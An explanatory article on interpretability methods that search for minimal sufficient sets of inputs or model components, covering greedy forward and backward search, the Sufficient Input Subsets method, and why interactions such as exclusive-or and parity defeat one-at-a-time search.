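# Finding minimal sets of inputs or components that reproduce a model's behaviour, and the interactions between them

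## Sufficient sets, minimal sets and interactions

Minimal-set methods are part of interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. They search for a small set of inputs or internal components that is enough to reproduce a given output. A model may take in hundreds of words, or run thousands of internal components, but depend on only a handful of them for a particular answer. The difficulty of finding that handful depends largely on interactions, which are the effects that several parts have together rather than individually.

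In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on 70,000 beer reviews to predict each reviewer's rating for aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. They treated any prediction of 0.85 or more as strongly positive, then looked for small groups of words that kept the prediction at 0.85 or more when every other word was blanked out. In some reviews three words were enough, such as "smell", "amazing" and "wonderful", or "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple". The median group made up 3.9 per cent of its review and the longest 17.3 per cent.

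The words that are enough for the network may not match the ones a person would pick. In some reviews, human annotators had marked the sentences that describe the aroma. For one review with a prediction of 0.928, those sentences alone gave a score about 0.30 lower, well under the threshold.

### Elements, removal and the value function

An *element* is a unit that the search can keep or remove, such as a word, a pixel or a component inside a network. *Removal* means replacing the element's value with a substitute, because most models cannot run on an input with missing values. Carter and colleagues used the average of all the network's word vectors as the substitute. Zero and a value from another input are common alternatives, and the choice can change the result. Removal is usually called masking in papers on inputs, and ablation or patching in papers on network internals.

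Let N be the full set of n elements and S any subset of it. The *value function* v(S) is the model's score when only the elements in S keep their original values. So v(N) is the score of the intact model, and v(∅) is the score with everything removed. In the beer example, v({smell, amazing, wonderful}) is the aroma rating that the network predicts from those three words. The score can be a probability, the unnormalised number from which that probability is computed, or an error.

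Much of the field uses this function. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods differ only in how they remove elements, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the results. Some give each element an attribution score, a number for its share in the output, while others return a subset of the elements.

### Elements inside a language model

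Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vectors, so later layers work from the original vectors plus all earlier updates.

An *attention head* is a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the token's vector. A layer contains many heads, which run in parallel, and a feed-forward block that transforms each position separately. To remove a head, a researcher replaces its output with a stand-in and runs the rest of the network normally. A researcher can also remove a single *edge*, the connection from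 one component to a later one, and leave the first component's other connections in place. A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a task.

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use in explanations. Some researchers therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite a vector inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a *feature*, and its strength varies from input to input. To remove a feature, researchers set its strength to zero or to an average and put the rebuilt vector back into the model. The rebuilding is imperfect, so the features always leave part of the original vector unaccounted for.

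### Sufficient and necessary sets

Given a threshold τ, such as the 0.85 used for the beer reviews, a set S is *sufficient* if v(S) ≥ τ, meaning that the verdict still holds when everything outside S is removed. S is *necessary* if v(N \ S) < τ, where N \ S is the set of all elements not in S, meaning that the verdict no longer holds when only S is removed.

Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. Suppose a model gives a positive verdict whenever A or B is present. Then {A} is sufficient but not necessary, because B alone preserves the verdict. If the model requires both A and B, {A} is necessary but not sufficient. In a real beer review, Carter and colleagues found three non-overlapping groups of words, each sufficient for the aroma verdict. The verdict changed only after all three groups were removed, so together they form a necessary set.

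Terminology varies between papers. Those in the logical tradition use the terms "sufficient reason" or "abductive explanation". *Why this and not that?* (2025) notes that some authors include minimality in the definition of a sufficient reason, while others add it separately. In *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), the counterpart of a necessary set is a "contrastive reason", a set of input features whose alteration changes the prediction.

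"Sufficient" also has two different meanings, and papers do not always specify which one they use. The definition above concerns one chosen replacement. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call this baseline sufficiency. For classifiers, they define it as the top-ranked class staying the same when the elements in S keep their original values and the others are set to a fixed baseline. *Robust* sufficiency requires the class to stay the same for every value of the missing elements within some domain, such as all inputs within a given distance of the original. An intermediate, probabilistic version requires the class to stay the same with probability at least 1 − δ when the missing values are drawn from a chosen distribution.

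A text example shows the difference between these meanings. The word "delicious" might be enough to keep a model's prediction positive when every other word is replaced by an uninformative average, but probably not when the neighbouring words could be anything, since they could be "not in the least". A set that is sufficient in the robust sense must contain enough words to rule out such cases.

A circuit that matches the full model under one replacement value may not match it under others. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits in image classifiers using a single replacement value, either zero or the mean, for the components outside the circuit. They then tested whether each circuit still matched the full model across a continuous range of replacement values. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits did, depending on the dataset and the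 replacement. These were small vision networks, and the figures may not carry over to language models, but they are reason enough to check which replacement values any "sufficient" set is sufficient for.

The choice of meaning depends on the use. Bassan and colleagues recommend the robust meaning where a single counterexample would matter, as in safety-critical systems. A fixed baseline is reasonable where it has a natural meaning, as with the mask token that some language models learn to treat as a missing word.

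### Sufficiency within a tolerance

A threshold suits a yes-or-no decision. When the output is a number, it is often more useful to ask how far the prediction moves. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) starts from an averaged prediction f_S(x): hold the elements in S at their values in the input x, draw the others from a reference distribution, and average the model's output f over the draws. With |a − b| as the distance between two predictions, the definitions are:

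- S is ε-sufficient if |f(x) − f_S(x)| ≤ ε, so that the averaged prediction lies within ε of the original.
- S is ε-necessary if |f_(N \ S)(x) − f_∅(x)| ≤ ε, so that removing S takes the prediction to within ε of its value with everything removed.

Both conditions differ from their threshold versions. A set of words that raises an aroma score from 0.90 to 0.99 passes a threshold of 0.85 but fails a tolerance of 0.05. Necessity is usually stricter, because removing S must eliminate nearly all of the model's response, not just bring the score below the threshold.

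An ε-sufficient set may not be ε-necessary if important elements remain outside it. But an ε-sufficient set S must share an element with every ε-necessary set T if S stays ε-sufficient whatever other elements are added to it, and ε is less than half the distance between f(x) and f_∅(x). Suppose S and T had no element in common. Removing T would leave all of S in place, so the prediction would be within ε of f(x). Because T is ε-necessary, the same prediction would also be within ε of f_∅(x). The distance between f(x) and f_∅(x) would then be at most 2ε, which contradicts the assumption about ε. Some sufficient sets don't meet the condition on S, because adding elements to them can make them insufficient.

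### Three notions of minimality

The full set N is always sufficient and tells nobody anything, so the interest lies in small sets. "Minimal" can mean at least three things:

- A sufficient set is *locally minimal* if dropping any single element destroys its sufficiency.
- It is *subset-minimal* if dropping any group of elements, of whatever size, destroys it.
- It is a *smallest* set (papers say "cardinally minimal") if no sufficient set anywhere has fewer elements.

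Every smallest set is subset-minimal and every subset-minimal set is locally minimal, but the reverse is not true in either case. Hadad and colleagues show that the three differ using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components, labelled here c₁ to c₆. The network combines the components by exclusive-or (XOR), under which two equal values cancel to 0. Component c₁ outputs x₂, c₂ and c₃ both output x₁, c₄ and c₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, and c₆ always outputs 0. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ XOR x₂, so the whole network outputs x₂. A set of components is sufficient if it also outputs x₂ for all inputs.

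| Set kept | What it computes | What happens when elements go | Strongest notion it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| {c₁, c₂, c₃} | x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁ = x₂ | Any single removal breaks it; removing c₂ and c₃ together does not | Locally minimal |
| {c₂, c₄} | x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂ | Every removal breaks it | Subset-minimal |
| {c₁} | x₂ | Nothing remains | Smallest |

In {c₁, c₂, c₃}, the effects of c₂ and c₃ cancel each other, and neither does anything useful. If only one is removed, the other corrupts the output, so a search that tests single removals will keep both.

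A locally minimal set cannot contain a smaller sufficient set if sufficiency is *monotonic*, meaning that adding elements to a sufficient set never breaks it. If a locally minimal set S contained a smaller sufficient set T, removing an element of S outside T would leave a set that still contains T. By monotonicity that set would be sufficient, so S would not be locally minimal. Local minimality and subset-minimality are therefore equivalent under monotonicity. A subset-minimal set may still not be the smallest sufficient set. For example, if a verdict requires either A alone or B and C together, {B, C} is subset-minimal, but {A} is smaller.

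Trained networks often violate monotonicity. In an example from Carter and colleagues, the classifier's confidence fell below the threshold of 0.7 as they removed pixels from a handwritten 9, then rose above it again as they removed more. Their paper is also an example of how the three notions of minimality get mixed in practice. They aim to find sets of minimal size, list subset-minimality among their formal criteria, and prove local minimality for the sets their algorithm returns. Removing any one word from the set "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple" would therefore make it insufficient, but the proof doesn't rule out a shorter sufficient set elsewhere in the review.

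### How many subsets there are

The direct way to find a smallest set is to compute v(S) for every S. Each element is either in or out, so n elements have 2ⁿ subsets. Sixteen elements give a manageable 65,536 subsets, and the software package *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) includes precomputed values for every subset in its test problems with up to 16 elements. Thirty elements give about 1.07 billion subsets, which would take about twelve days to compute at a thousand model runs per second. Forty elements would take about 35 years. A network with 12 layers of 12 attention heads has 144 heads, far too many for this method.

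Checking the smallest subsets first helps only when the answer is very small. A review of 200 words contains about 1.3 million groups of three words but 82 billion groups of six. Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set is NP-complete even with one fixed baseline, so an efficient algorithm for all networks is unlikely to exist. Practical methods therefore examine a small fraction of the subsets, and what they miss depends on how the elements combine.

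### The interaction between two elements

For two elements A and B, with everything else removed, the *pairwise interaction* is

I(A, B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

The formula subtracts the separate gains, v(A) − v(∅) and v(B) − v(∅), from the joint gain, v(AB) − v(∅). Equivalently, it is the gain from adding B when A is present minus the gain from adding B when A is absent. A positive value indicates *synergy*, where the joint gain is greater than the sum of the separate gains. A negative value indicates *redundancy*, where the elements can substitute for each other and the joint gain is less than that sum. Muschalik and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of synergy, because specifying an exact location requires both.

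When the effects add up, the interaction is zero. Let v(∅) = 0, v(A) = 0.5, v(B) = 0.5 and v(AB) = 1. Then I(A, B) = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, and the separate effects of A and B are enough to predict their joint effect.

An interaction value can depend on which other elements are present. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form, with a set T of other elements kept throughout: v(T ∪ AB) − v(T ∪ A) − v(T ∪ B) + v(T). Two elements can be additive on their own and interact once a third is present, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out. Interactions of three or more elements have their own formulas. According to *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024), the value equals synergy minus redundancy,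 so it shows only which is larger, and a value of zero may mean that the two cancel. The value also depends on which score is used. Two words that contribute independently to the number from which a probability is computed can look redundant in the probability itself, because the probability has little room to rise as it nears 1.

Interactions make minimal sets difficult to find. Without interactions of any order, v(S) would equal v(∅) plus the sum of the elements' separate gains. A smallest sufficient set could then be found with n + 1 model runs, by measuring v(∅) and each element alone, ranking the elements by gain, and adding them from the top until the total reaches τ. Carter and colleagues prove that their procedure finds such a top-ranked set for models that pass a weighted sum of the inputs through an increasing function. In a model with interactions, the ranking can change whenever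 an element is added or removed.

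## Greedy search: adding or removing one element at a time

In a model without interactions, ranking the elements once is enough to build a smallest sufficient set. Greedy search adapts this to models with interactions by ranking the elements again after every change. At each step it tries every single addition or removal, makes the one that gives the highest score, and never reverses it.

### Forward selection and backward elimination

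*Forward selection* starts from nothing:

1. Let S be the empty set.
2. For every element i outside S, compute v(S ∪ {i}).
3. Add the element with the highest result.
4. Stop if v(S) ≥ τ. Otherwise return to step 2.

*Backward elimination* starts from everything:

1. Let S be the full set N.
2. For every element i in S, compute v(S \ {i}).
3. Remove the element whose removal leaves the highest score.
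4. Return to step 2. Either stop when every further removal would take the score below τ, or continue until S is empty and pick a set from the path afterwards.

The first step takes n model calls, the next takes n − 1, and so on, so a full run in either direction takes n(n + 1)/2 calls. For a review of 200 words that is 20,100 calls, or about 20 seconds at a thousand calls per second. Stopping early can avoid most of these calls. Forward selection needs only 1,572 calls if it reaches the threshold with eight words, and backward elimination needs few calls when nearly all the elements have to stay. The calls within a step are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) can run them together, but the steps must run in sequence.

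### Sufficient Input Subsets

Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), the method that Carter and colleagues applied to beer reviews, uses backward elimination. They chose this direction because of interactions between elements. Backward elimination measures each element with all the other remaining elements in place, so it can detect an element that only has an effect in combination with another. Forward selection starts by measuring each element alone, when such an element has no effect.

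*BackSelect*, one of the three procedures in SIS, runs backward elimination until no elements remain, putting each removed element on top of a stack. The elements whose removal did the least harm end up at the bottom, and those that stayed longest end up at the top.

*FindSIS* starts with an empty set and moves elements into it from the top of the stack, one at a time, until the score reaches τ. The result is one sufficient set.

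*SIScollection* masks that set and runs BackSelect and FindSIS again on the elements that are left. It repeats this until the leftover elements together score below τ. (The printed pseudocode returns every set except the last one, which contradicts the paper's own Proposition 2 and is probably a slip.)

The sets in a collection never overlap. This keeps their number small, but means SIS can miss sufficient sets that share an element. If {A, B} and {A, C} are both sufficient and SIS finds {A, B} first, it masks A and can no longer find {A, C}.

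BackSelect could save time by stopping at the first drop below the threshold, but the score sometimes recovers. For the handwritten 9 described earlier, the last set before the first drop had a confidence of 0.700. Carter and colleagues continued removing pixels and reached a much smaller set with a confidence of 0.704. At the first drop, removing any single pixel would have taken the score below the threshold, but removing more pixels brought it back above. FindSIS starts with the smallest sets on the path and builds up, so it returns the smallest sufficient set on that path.

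Carter and colleagues prove two properties of the output:

- Proposition 1: removing any single element from a set in the collection makes that set insufficient. Each set is also the smallest sufficient one among all the subsets that its BackSelect run considered.
- Proposition 2: if the search masks every set in the collection and some elements remain, the score of the remaining elements is below τ.

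The local minimality in Proposition 1 follows from the order of the stack. Suppose FindSIS returns S, having added i last. It added i because S \ {i} was insufficient, meaning v(S \ {i}) < τ. When BackSelect reached S, it removed i because that left the highest score of any single removal. Removing any other element from S therefore also leaves a score below τ.

Proposition 2 follows from the stopping rule of SIScollection and covers only the remaining elements as a whole. Because the score can rise again as elements are removed, a smaller group among them could still be sufficient, and SIS would miss it. SIS also identifies no elements when the fully masked input already passes the threshold, because the decision then requires no evidence from the input.

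Finding k sets takes O(n²k) model calls, or roughly 60,000 for three sets in a 200-word review. If a GPU runs all the calls in each step in parallel, the search takes O(nk) sequential steps.

### A worked example

Take three elements, A, B and C, and a threshold of 0.85. The score v(S) is 0.95 if S contains both B and C, 0.90 if it contains A but not both B and C, and 0 otherwise.

| Elements kept | v(S) | Sufficient? |
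|---|---|---|
| None, {B} or {C} | 0 | No |
| {A}, {A, B} or {A, C} | 0.90 | Yes |
| {B, C} or {A, B, C} | 0.95 | Yes |

Forward selection tries each element alone and gets 0.90 for A, 0 for B and 0 for C. It adds A, passes the threshold and stops after three calls. It returns {A}, the smallest sufficient set, but never reports B and C.

BackSelect starts from {A, B, C}, which has a score of 0.95. Removing A keeps the score at 0.95, while removing B or C lowers it to 0.90, so BackSelect removes A first. Removing either element from {B, C} lowers the score to 0. Suppose BackSelect breaks the tie by removing B, and then removes C. The stack is now A, B, C from bottom to top.

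FindSIS takes C from the top and gets a score of 0. It then adds B, and {B, C} scores 0.95, so this is the first set. SIScollection masks B and C. A alone scores 0.90, so the search continues and returns {A} as the second set. With A masked as well, the score is 0, so the search ends with the collection {B, C}, {A}.

SIS finds both sets that are sufficient for the model's decision, but it reports the larger one first. It removed A first because doing so did not lower the score while B and C were present. The order depended on the scores rather than the sizes of the sets. If A had scored 0.95 and the pair 0.90, SIS would have reported {A} first.

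Carter and colleagues generalise this case. Suppose there are several non-overlapping groups of elements, and each group's score reaches the threshold but falls below it if any member is missing. If the model's score is the maximum of the group scores, SIS returns exactly those groups, in order of score. If the model's score is the minimum, it reaches the threshold only when every group is complete, so SIS returns their union as a single set.

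### What SIS found in reviews, DNA and digits

For most of the beer reviews, SIS returned only one or two sets. BackSelect could remove most of a review with little effect on the predicted aroma rating, which then fell quickly as the last few words were removed. The words it removed first were generally evidence against a high rating. Carter and colleagues also ran the method on strongly negative predictions (0.45 or less), for which a single word such as "awful" or "vomit" was often sufficient.

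Each set explains one prediction. To find out what a model relies on in general, Carter and colleagues collected the sets from many inputs and clustered them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby items using only the distance between each pair. For reviews, the distance depended on how many words two sets shared. The positive aroma sets formed seven clusters, including one around "creme brulee" and another around oak, vanilla and chocolate.

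In the DNA experiments, the sufficient sets could be checked against known biology. A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to DNA at sites with a characteristic sequence, called its motif. Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets, each for one transcription factor, and trained a separate convolutional network on each to predict whether the protein would bind to a stretch of 101 bases. They set each threshold so that only the top 10 per cent of predictions passed, and usually found one sufficient set per sequence. The sets matched the motifs in JASPAR, a public database, more closely than the selections of the other methods they tried, including the attribution methods integrated gradients and LIME. For one protein, the sets formed two clusters of short, unbroken sequences that both aligned with the known motif. SIS does not favour neighbouring elements, so the unbroken runs reflect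 what the network had learned.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the sufficient sets for the digit 4 fell into eight clusters. One consisted of parallel slanted lines, which the other digits lack. The method also helped to explain errors. Carter and colleagues altered an image of a 9 so that the network confidently classified it as a 4. The change was too slight to interpret easily by eye, but the sufficient sets for the altered image resembled the usual sets for a 4, which showed where the alteration had added evidence for a 4.

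Clustering can also show differences in what two equally accurate models rely on. For the beer reviews, Carter and colleagues compared their original LSTM, which processes a review word by word, with a convolutional network that detects patterns in windows of three words. Their test errors were almost the same (0.025 and 0.026). When the researchers clustered the sets from both models together, the "delicious" and "very nice" clusters came entirely from the convolutional network, while 70 per cent of a cluster around "complex aroma" came from the LSTM. The convolutional network seemed to rely more on general praise, which would make it worse at telling a good smell from a good taste. On MNIST, a convolutional network relied on connected strokes in a small part of the digit, while a simpler fully connected network relied on pixels spread across the whole shape.

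Carter and colleagues also gave each model the sets found for the other, and these were usually insufficient. That is weaker evidence of a difference between architectures, because a set that is sufficient for one trained network can be just as inadequate for another copy of the same architecture. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept the 5 per cent of pixels that backward elimination removed last from each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The network used for the search classified 94.8 per cent of these reduced images correctly. A second copy, trained from different random starting values, classified 25.8 per cent correctly, and networks of two other architectures classified 29.2 and 27.5 per cent correctly.

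### Removing many pixels per step

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and finding one set took 30 to 60 seconds. The photographs in ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, have 89,401 pixels at the size the 2020 paper used. One full run of BackSelect on such an image would take about 4 billion model calls. Carter and colleagues introduced *Batched Gradient SIS* for these images, which makes two approximations.

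The method replaces the trial removals with a gradient. Each pixel has a mask value, which is 0 when the pixel is kept and 1 when it is fully masked. The gradient measures how fast the score would change as each mask value starts to rise, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Masking the pixels with the highest gradient values should raise the score most or lower it least.

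The method then masks a batch of top-ranked pixels before computing the gradient again. FindSIS works as before, except that it restores entire batches until the score reaches the threshold. With b pixels per batch, finding a set takes about n/b gradient calculations. Carter and colleagues used batches of 100, which meant roughly 900 calculations per set, and processed 32 images in one to two minutes on ten GPUs.

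FindSIS still checks each set by running the model, so every set is sufficient, but it may be larger than a set from the original method. The argument for local minimality no longer holds. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which may differ from that of full removal, and ranking 100 pixels by their separate gradients ignores interactions among them. Some pixels in the last restored batch may also be unnecessary.

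On ImageNet, the sets that kept the Inception v3 network at least 90 per cent confident covered 9.1 per cent of the image on average. Class averages ranged from 1.1 per cent for bearskin hats to 40.0 per cent for English foxhounds. Many of the sets looked meaningless to people and lay near the edges of the image.

The position of a set can depend on details of the search. On CIFAR-10, the pixels that one network needed appeared to cluster along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues traced this to the way the program handled ties, since many removals left exactly the same score and it always broke such ties in the same way. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to vary the tie-breaking, the pixels moved towards the centre. The gradient version, even when it removed one pixel at a time, found sets near the edges of images where the original method had found different sets. All of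 these sets were sufficient, but their positions partly reflect how the algorithm searches, so it is worth rerunning a search with random tie-breaking before interpreting them.

### Trimming personal data

Greedy removal can also be used to reduce the personal data a system processes. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, limits this processing to what is necessary for a stated purpose. In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) treated this as a minimal-set problem for recommender systems. They looked for the smallest set of items from a user's history, such as films watched or songs played, that keeps recommendation quality at or above a chosen share of the original. They measured quality with NDCG@100, a score for the top 100 recommendations that gives more weight to higher positions.

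Leysen and colleagues tested two recommenders, EASE and ItemKNN, on data from Netflix, MovieLens and the Million Song Dataset. Both models compute recommendations from a matrix of similarities between items. They compared forward selection with a version of backward elimination that, unlike SIS, stops as soon as no single removal would meet the quality target. The table gives the share of the history that remained and the number of model calls for a target of 98 per cent of the original quality.

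| Model and data | Forward: history kept | Forward: calls | Backward: history kept | Backward: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE, Netflix | 77.3% | 7,084 | 49.3% | 6,258 |
| EASE, MovieLens | 75.0% | 2,403 | 60.8% | 1,896 |
| EASE, Million Song | 75.4% | 1,229 | 67.3% | 834 |
| ItemKNN, Netflix | 30.1% | 2,703 | 30.0% | 7,221 |
| ItemKNN, MovieLens | 18.3% | 485 | 22.6% | 2,559 |
| ItemKNN, Million Song | 58.2% | 959 | 49.1% | 1,079 |

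Backward elimination did better when much of the history had to be kept. Forward selection needed much less computation when a small part was enough, and on MovieLens with ItemKNN it also found smaller sets. Leysen and colleagues suggest that backward elimination preserves dependencies between items better because it starts with all of them, though they did not test this explanation separately.

When the full original quality was required, almost none of the history could be removed. With EASE, backward elimination kept at least 97.8 per cent of it on all three datasets. With ItemKNN on Netflix, backward elimination kept 92.5 per cent and forward selection kept 99.8 per cent. The amount of data that counts as "necessary" therefore depends heavily on the model and the chosen quality target.

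The search compared the model's ranking from each trimmed history with its ranking from the full history, not with what users went on to watch. Leysen and colleagues separately checked the results against interactions they had held back. For EASE on Netflix, the histories trimmed by backward elimination kept 98.2 per cent of the original quality on that test, close to the target.

### Pruning a language model's reasoning

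In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) applied backward elimination to the chains of reasoning that language models often write before they answer, treating each token as an element. They deleted tokens instead of replacing them, so the remaining text had no gaps. They stopped at a chosen length rather than at a threshold, so the search ranks tokens but does not guarantee that the remaining ones are sufficient.

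Singh and Hakkani-Tür tried two scores. The answer-only score is the log-probability that the model gives to the answer, given the question and the shortened reasoning. The joint score, which they used for their main results, is the log-probability of the shortened reasoning and the answer together, given the question. It favours text that is likely under the model as well as text that supports the answer.

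The number of model calls grows quickly with the length of the chain. Removing 30 per cent of a 250-token chain takes about 16,000 calls. Doing this for 8,000 chains from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, took about 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

In 1,000 GSM8K chains, greedy removal tended to keep numbers, equations and other mathematical symbols until late and to drop pronouns and similar references early. The pattern was weaker under the answer-only score, which removed most kinds of token at closer to the same rate. So the joint score accounts for part of the apparent preference for symbols, and the answer alone depends less clearly on one kind of token.

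Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained weaker models on the shortened chains to test whether the chains kept useful content. On GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro, these models answered more questions correctly than models trained on chains that other methods had cut to the same length. One of those methods, TokenSkip, relies on token-importance labels from GPT-4. The result shows that the shortened chains are useful for training, but it is less direct evidence that the original model needed the remaining tokens for its answer. Singh and Hakkani-Tür do not present the rankings as an account of the model's internal computation. Their experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and only chains that had led to correct answers.

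They also measured how much the ranking changes during the search. At several stages, they compared the tokens the search removed next with those predicted by the ranking on the full chain and by a ranking recomputed shortly before. The recomputed ranking was consistently more accurate, by the widest margin at intermediate lengths. How much a token matters therefore depends on which other tokens are still present, and using the initial ranking throughout would have removed different tokens.

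## Why one-at-a-time search misses variables that matter only together

A greedy search evaluates each element by how much the score changes when that element alone is added to or removed from the current set. This is enough when elements act independently, but if two elements matter only as a pair, or can replace each other, the change can be zero even for elements that the output depends on. Which elements the search misses depends largely on whether it adds or removes them.

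### Two elements, four cases

The table gives the score v of every subset of {A, B} in four simple cases. The *gain* is how much the score rises when we add A to the empty set, v(A) − v(∅). The *loss* is how much it falls when we remove A from the full pair, v(AB) − v(B). A and B are interchangeable in every row, so the gain and loss are the same for B.

| Case | v(∅) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Gain | Loss | Interaction |
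|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or, random replacement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The AND model needs both elements, and the OR model needs at least one. In the exclusive-or row, A and B are bits, and the model outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A coin toss replaces each removed bit, and the score is the probability that the output stays the same. If one bit is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other bit is, so keeping A alone scores no better than keeping nothing.

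Adding one element to an empty set does not change the score for AND or exclusive-or. Removing one element from the pair changes the score for both, but not for OR, because the remaining element keeps the score at 1.

The interaction equals the loss minus the gain, so synergy makes an element look more important when it is removed than when it is added, and redundancy does the reverse. Averaging the loss and the gain hides this difference. For two elements, the Shapley value, a common attribution score, is this average, so each element scores 0.5 in the first three rows.

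In the OR case, removing either A or B alone leaves the score unchanged, but a search that measures again after each removal still finds a sufficient set. Backward elimination removes A, finds that removing B would now lower the score by 1, and returns {B}. The result doesn't show that {A} would also have been sufficient. The search fails if it measures each variable once and then removes both, because the score drops from 1 to 0. Attention heads that back each other up in language models can produce the same pattern.

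Forward selection solves the AND case when A and B are the only elements, because it has to add one of them and the other then has a gain of 1. But suppose the model has 50 other elements, each with a gain of 0.001. Forward selection adds all 50 before A or B, because A and B each have a gain of zero until the other has been added.

### What the replacement hides

The result in the exclusive-or row depends on replacing removed bits with coin tosses. If removed bits are replaced with 0 instead, and the score is the model's output, then for A = B = 1 we get v(∅) = 0, v(A) = 1, v(B) = 1 and v(AB) = 0. Adding either bit alone changes the output, which is enough to show that the bit matters.

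If A is 1 and B is 0, the four scores are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Only adding A changes the score, because B's original value is the same as its replacement. A search would report {A} as sufficient, even though the output would change if B were 1.

For AND with both bits at 1, replacing the removed bits with zero gives the row in the table. Replacing them with coin tosses gives 0.25 with neither bit kept, 0.5 with either one and 1 with both, so adding the first bit gains 0.25. Adding a single bit therefore shows a gain for AND only with coin tosses, and for exclusive-or only with zeros. Whether the gain is zero depends on both the model and the replacement. For OR with both bits at 1, removing one bit leaves the output unchanged under either replacement.

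### Useless alone, useful together

Statisticians encountered this problem in feature selection, the task of choosing which variables to train a model on, long before anyone tried to explain neural networks. In feature selection, a subset's score is usually the accuracy of a model that uses only those variables, so the missing variables don't need replacement values.

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) illustrates the problem with small constructed datasets. In one, two classes of points differ on average in the first variable but not in the second. The second variable cannot separate the classes at all by itself, but adding it to the first improves the separation. This can happen when both variables carry the same noise. For example, a microphone that picks up only the hum of a room records none of a speaker's words, but subtracting its signal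 from a recording of both the speech and the hum makes the speech clearer.

Another dataset repeats the exclusive-or pattern with four clumps of points at the corners of a square, where opposite corners are in the same class. The two classes overlap completely along either axis alone, but they are easy to separate using both axes together, though not with a straight line.

Forward selection can find both variables in the first dataset because one is informative on its own, and the other's value becomes measurable once that one is selected. In the second dataset, neither variable is informative on its own, so the search has no basis for selecting either.

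When there are thousands of variables and few examples, ranking the variables one by one and discarding the weakest before any proper search can remove variables that are useful only together, as Guyon and Elisseeff's datasets show. They also found that two perfectly correlated variables are redundant but two strongly correlated ones can still complement each other, so strong correlation is not a safe reason to discard one. Even so, their checklist suggests that anyone unsure where to start try forward selection with a linear model, a greedy search that adds one variable at a time. Greedy search needs little computation, and trying fewer subsets leaves less room for overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training data. Where variables may depend on each other, they advise adding products of variables to the list of candidates.

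### Three variables among a thousand

Parity extends exclusive-or to more variables. The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has 1,000 input bits and outputs the parity of three of them, and we replace each removed bit with a coin toss. If even one of the three bits is random, so is the output. The score is therefore 0.5 for every set missing at least one of the three bits, and 1 for every set that contains all three.

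None of the 1,000 single bits shows a signal, and neither does any of the 499,500 pairs. The smallest sets that could show one are triples, and there are

1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000

of them. At a thousand scores per second, testing them all takes about two days. Parity of four bits would mean testing 41 billion sets, which takes about 16 months.

Forward selection does badly here because every candidate has the same score until two of the three bits are in the set. The third bit then scores higher than the other candidates. If the search breaks ties at random, it adds about 500 bits on average, only three of which matter, before it reaches a score of 1.

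### Why removal can find them

Backward elimination starts with all 1,000 bits, including the three relevant ones. Removing any of the 997 irrelevant bits leaves the score at 1, while removing a relevant one drops it to 0.5. The search therefore discards the irrelevant bits one at a time and stops at the right three after computing about 500,000 scores, roughly 1/300 of the number needed to score every triple.

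A simpler version needs only 1,000 scores. It goes through the bits once, in any order, and drops each one whose removal leaves the set sufficient. The blog post *Feature Importance* gives a related example with a perfect model of three-bit parity. Shuffling the values of any one bit across the dataset lowers the model's accuracy to 50 per cent, although no bit helps predict the parity by itself.

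*On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, by Peña and Nilsson, shows when removing variables one at a time is guaranteed to succeed. The result applies to variables with a finite number of values and uses the best possible classifier for each subset. It assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring and that there is never a tie for the most likely class. Under these conditions, exactly one minimal subset reaches the lowest possible error, and backward search finds it in whatever order it removes the variables. This subset contains exactly the variables whose removal from the full set raises the error, so one test per variable is enough.

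Those conditions exclude exact copies, because a variable and its copy can never take different values. Suppose each of the three parity bits has a copy, and the classifier can use either version. Removing any one of the six variables does not reduce accuracy, so a method that tests each variable once against the full set would discard all six. Backward elimination measures accuracy again after each removal and keeps one version of each bit. The order of removal determines which of eight equally good triples remains.

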